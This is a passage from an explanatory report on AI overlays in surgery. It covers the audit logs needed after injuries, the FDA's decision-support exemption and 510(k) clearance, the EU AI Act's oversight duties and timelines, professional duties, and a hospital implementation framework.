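Reports about other AI devices are also hard to interpret. Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports from 2021 to October 2025 that involved products on the agency's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses and concluded that only one was a real miss, but it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

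### What a log would have to record

To determine whether an overlay contributed to an injury, investigators would have to reconstruct a few seconds of the operation. A saved copy of the surgical video isn't enough, because it may not include the overlay. *Evolving surgical teams* describes a hypothetical operating room with something like an aircraft's flight recorder. In the gallbladder example, the recorder would need to keep at least the following records.

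| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The plain video and the picture on each screen | Could the surgeon have recognized the duct, and what did the overlay add or hide? |
| Software version, settings and confidence values | Was there a known fault, or had somebody changed a threshold? |
| Which screens were on, and who was in the room | Who could have seen the warning? |
| Every alert, with the name of anyone who answered or silenced it | Did the warning reach someone who could act on it? |
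| Sound from the room | Did anyone object, and what did the surgeon reply? |
| Times when the surgeon closed a clip or cut | Did the warning come before the injury? |

The clocks on the devices that record the warning and the clip must agree. If the red zone appears at 10:42:07 and the clip closes at 10:42:08, the surgeon had one second to react. But if the two clocks differ by three seconds, the warning may have come after the clip closed. The King's College paper lists data synchronization as an unsolved problem for operating rooms that record so much.

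Even a complete log shows only what people could see, not what they noticed. In the experiments on inattentional blindness, surgeons missed objects in plain view. Eye tracking could show where the surgeon looked, but someone can look straight at a red patch without noticing it. A spoken reply such as "I see the red, but that's the artery" is much better evidence that the surgeon noticed the patch.

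The hospital should keep its own copy of the log, because the manufacturer may be a defendant. It also needs access to the exact version of the software that was running, so that an independent expert can rerun the plain video through it. A system that keeps learning after the operation might give a different answer a month later.

Staff may resist this much recording if they expect lawyers to use it against them, and the juror experiments give them some reason to expect this. But missing records can hurt them as well. German courts presume that a doctor did not take an essential step if the medical record should mention it but doesn't. A surgeon who checked the duct carefully before overriding the software would want proof of that check.

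The logs must also be kept for years. Ralph had her operation in June 2022, and her case was still in court more than three and a half years later. Protective orders cover the material in both Texas lawsuits and kept Reuters from reviewing it. If the cases end in private settlements, other hospitals that use TruDi may never learn what the records showed.

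## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

Regulators can set conditions before a hospital uses the software, whereas a lawsuit comes after an injury. In the United States and the European Union, most of these conditions concern whether the product is safe and accurate. Only a few concern how its output reaches the people in the operating room and who must oversee it.

### When decision support escapes regulation in the United States

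An American developer first has to establish whether its software is a medical device at all. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To stay outside device regulation, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
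- It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Most AI tools that guide surgeons and anesthesiologists fail the first condition. The FDA does not mention surgical video, but it counts any picture taken for a medical purpose as a medical image, and identifying normal or abnormal structures as analysis. GoNoGoNet and Eureka both analyze images in this sense. The Hypotension Prediction Index fails because it analyzes a pressure wave. A single blood-pressure result would count as medical information, but the FDA treats a continuous series of measurements as a pattern, and software that analyzes patterns remains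 a device.

These tools also fail the fourth condition, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the software's reasons when they face a critical, time-sensitive decision. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that helps with planning by estimating a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. But it does intend to regulate software that predicts death during an operation from near real-time measurements and prompts an immediate response.

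Two programs could therefore give the same advice about a gallbladder, and only one might be regulated as a device. A program that listed surgical options the day before surgery, using the patient's age, laboratory results and the radiologist's written report, might not be regulated. It would become a device if it read the scan itself or gave its advice while the surgeon was deciding where to cut.

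For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling describe in plain language the intended user, the required input data, and how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The agency also recommends that the output identify missing or corrupted data. To avoid overloading the clinician, the most useful information should come first, with more detail available on request.

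This advice would suit a surgical overlay well, but it describes how software can qualify for an exemption that overlays can't get. Overlays go through device review, which is stricter because the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell the product. That review doesn't give the surgeon any more time to check an area the overlay marks green.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised this guidance on January 6 and replaced that version on January 29 with one containing minor corrections. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the January 6 revision without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of that size. The agency's commissioner presented that revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The guidance is not legally binding, and developers may meet the law in other ways.

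According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance expected exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now accepts a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, and it no longer rules out risk scores. Little seems to be lost by dropping the preference for several options, because radiologists in the language model experiment followed wrong suggestions more often when the model gave them a list.

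The FDA's guidance warns that automation bias grows when people must act urgently. Cooley objects that the agency still cites only one aerospace paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. That is thin support for a medical rule, but the later experiments with radiologists, pathologists and surgeons make the general concern hard to dismiss. The evidence that urgency increases the bias is weaker. In the pathology experiment, a countdown made experts rely more on the AI, but wrong advice misled them equally often with and without the countdown.

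### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Most AI devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety.

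Suppose a company wants to sell an overlay that outlines the bile duct, using a competitor's existing overlay as the predicate. It could run its software on recorded operations, compare the outlines with ones that expert surgeons drew, and show that they are at least as accurate as the predicate's. That would be useful evidence about the outlines, but it would not show how often surgeons reject a wrong one or whether an assistant who notices the error speaks up. A comparison with the predicate can't provide that evidence if nobody tested the predicate in a working team.

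The FDA can ask for clinical data or for tests with the intended users, but a test in which surgeons use the software one at a time would leave out the rest of the operating team. Unless the labeling restricts where a cleared overlay can be displayed, one hospital could show it only on the surgeon's console while another shows it on a wall monitor, where more of the team could catch its mistakes.

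### What the European Union asks of companies and hospitals

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to cover the vast majority of AI medical devices, including software for clinical decision support. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which in surgery is usually the hospital.

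The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. myctrl.tools' *Human Oversight* also lists the ability to disregard the output and to stop the system.

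Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In the trial that Sánchez described, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. A surgeon could likewise read a warning about automation bias in a product manual and still accept a green zone over the main bile duct. The requirement for effective oversight could do more if regulators read it as a demand for evidence that users catch errors, which a company could provide by testing its display with planted mistakes.

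Stopping the system also means different things for different tools. Anyone can turn off an overlay without touching the patient, but a robotic arm holding tissue away from an artery must stop without letting go, and someone must be ready to take over.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, here the hospital, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, deployers are free to organize their own resources for this. A hospital could therefore choose surgeon-first distribution, a shared display or role-specific displays, as long as it followed the manufacturer's instructions and assigned oversight to suitable people.

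### When the European duties begin

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It postponed the duties for AI in medical devices by a year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Duty to train staff in AI literacy begins |
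| July 27, 2026 | The amendment takes effect and softens that duty |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 begin to apply to high-risk AI in medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Many systems may stay outside the rules for longer. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of an overlay in the EU in early 2028, it can keep selling the same model after August 2028 without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and to hesitate over redesigns that would make the display safer. The 2030 deadline limits this exemption for systems intended for public authorities, so it could matter a great deal whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

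The AI literacy duty is already in force, and it covers more of the team than Article 14 does. It applies to all staff who deal with the operation and use of an AI system, which would include a circulating nurse who connects the equipment. Since July, hospitals have had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

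The AI Act also overlaps with the EU's medical device law. The European Parliament proposed moving products such as medical devices out of the Act's direct scope, but lawmakers did this only for machinery, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Manufacturers of AI medical devices will therefore have to satisfy both laws. The Commission can remove duplicate requirements where device law gives equal or better protection. That power covers the manufacturer's duties under Article 14, but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people.

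A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission would write them into device law instead. An expert quoted by Medical Device Network is unsure whether all of the Act's requirements would ever be added to device law. The expert warns against leaving the important ones in "prolonged hiatus" and singles out Article 14 as necessary.

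The amendment may also apply different rules to different people's screens. It narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only purposes such as user assistance or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. A component that predicts which instruments the scrub nurse will need might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, while the surgeon's overlay stays within them. The danger from a late or wrong instrument depends on when it happens, since a missing clip matters far more during bleeding than during closure.

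### What each profession expects of its members

American professional bodies give final authority to different people for different parts of the patient's care. The American College of Surgeons holds the primary attending surgeon personally responsible for the patient's welfare throughout the operation. The American Society of Anesthesiologists lets anesthesiologists delegate monitoring and other tasks but not overall responsibility for the patient's anesthesia care. The American Nurses Association's code of ethics, which the Association of periOperative Registered Nurses applies to operating-room nursing, makes nurses accountable for their own judgments and expects them to act when a colleague's practice puts a patient at risk.

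These duties are compatible in most operations, but they don't form a single chain of authority. In the example where the patient's blood pressure had fallen to 52, the surgeon could cite responsibility for the patient's welfare and ask for three more minutes, while the anesthesiologist could cite responsibility for the circulation and refuse. The nurses' code would support a nurse who objected, but it would not give the nurse authority to decide.

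These general duties also do not settle who should see an overlay. Writing in the American College of Surgeons' *Bulletin*, Jacobs asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer is accountable when AI contributes to harm. Jacobs calls for standards like those that the College and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, created for surgical safety in the last century, and argues that patients should know who or what is performing their operation. The article is one surgeon's opinion, and a disclaimer separates it from the College's position. It focuses on the surgeon's relationship with the patient and does not discuss how the team should share the AI's output.

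### What a hospital would have to settle

A hospital that buys an overlay has to turn these general duties into local rules. *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, by Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues, offers one plan for doing so. The researchers interviewed ten surgeons, six nurses, two trainees and two biomedical engineers about GoNoGoNet and held focus groups with six patients, though their abstract gives slightly higher numbers. Several of the researchers had also worked on studies of GoNoGoNet.

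The staff wanted different things from the same software. Some surgeons would leave the overlay on, while others would switch it on occasionally to check that they were still in a safe zone. One wanted to see only marks with at least 90% confidence, and others wanted a yellow zone that would prompt them to slow down. The framework therefore lets users choose. The table lists the framework's suggestions alongside the decisions a hospital would still have to make.

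| Question | SMART-OR's suggestion | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| When does the overlay appear? | Always, on request, near a danger zone, for teaching only, or in review after surgery | Who chooses, and what the rest of the team sees |
| How confident must the software be? | Let users set the threshold | Who may change it, and whether the system records the change |
| What if the surgeon disagrees with the AI? | Train surgeons in when to override it | What to do if a colleague agrees with the AI |
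| Who deals with a fault? | Nurses first, then engineers | Who takes over the nurse's other work meanwhile |
| How long does extra support last? | In the room for two weeks, then less each month until ordinary IT staff take over | What would make the hospital withdraw the software |

A hospital might let surgeons raise the confidence threshold for green zones but not lower it. By the earlier calculation, showing a mark at 90% confidence is worthwhile only when a wrong mark does less than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. A wrong mark that leads to a cut bile duct probably does much more harm than that.

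Letting each surgeon choose how the overlay is displayed also creates a problem for the rest of the team. If one surgeon uses an overlay that appears only near danger, a clear picture means the software has found no threat. The same picture may mean only that the overlay is off when another surgeon switches it on and off by hand. A nurse who works with both surgeons could easily confuse the two meanings. The hospital could limit the choice to two or three modes and show the current one in a corner of the screen.

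One surgeon suggested that a trainee could operate with the overlay while the supervisor watched the ordinary video. This was meant for teaching, but it might also help catch errors, because a wrong green zone on the overlay could not mislead the supervisor directly. However, the supervisor would still share the trainee's camera view.

Lia and colleagues have not yet shown that their framework makes operations safer. They based it on short interviews with people recruited through one academic institution. They compare their findings with the introduction of electronic health records, citing Kaiser Permanente's $4 billion system as a success and the UK's £10 billion national program as a failure. Those cases support their advice to involve users early and introduce software in stages, but they are less informative about an overlay that a surgeon has to judge within seconds.

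The interviews also included no anesthesiologists, although the researchers name them as part of the team that needs coordinated training. A hospital that used only this framework might never ask how the anesthesiologist learns that the AI has prompted a change of plan.

### Several people, one overseer

The framework's training plan teaches surgeons what they need to know to judge the AI, including its training data, its limits and what to do when they disagree with it. Nurses learn to set up and fix the system, so they may not know how often a red zone is wrong. That division makes sense if the surgeon is the only overseer, but it would leave a nurse poorly prepared to challenge a wrong green zone.

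The FDA's test for exempt software rests on a similar assumption. "An HCP" (health care professional) must be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The definition includes nurses and physician assistants, so the software doesn't have to be for a doctor, but the explanation only has to suit the intended user. Software for surgeons could meet this requirement even if four other people saw its advice and couldn't understand the reasons.

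The AI Act refers to overseers in the plural, so a hospital may appoint several. It does not specify how they should divide the work or what happens if they disagree. The Act requires two people only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Applying that rule to every surgical overlay would be impractical, and the earlier calculation suggests that requiring a second surgeon's agreement would block a lot of good advice. The rule would be more reasonable just before the surgeon clips the duct.

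Article 26 also requires an overseer to have both competence and authority, but in an operating room these are often split between people. An anesthesiologist can demand a pause for an unstable patient but may not be able to read the overlay. An assistant may recognize the duct but has to ask the surgeon to stop. The surgeon has both competence and authority on anatomy, but someone else needs to catch the error when the surgeon accepts a wrong overlay.

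Hospitals could reduce the problem by assigning oversight by decision instead of by product. In the gallbladder example, the surgeon would oversee advice about where to cut, and the anesthesiologist would oversee the blood-pressure forecast. Both would oversee the co-pilot's option to let out some gas and wait. The assistant would have the narrower task of naming the duct before the overlay comes on. The assistant would also need training in the overlay's common errors and clear permission to call a pause.
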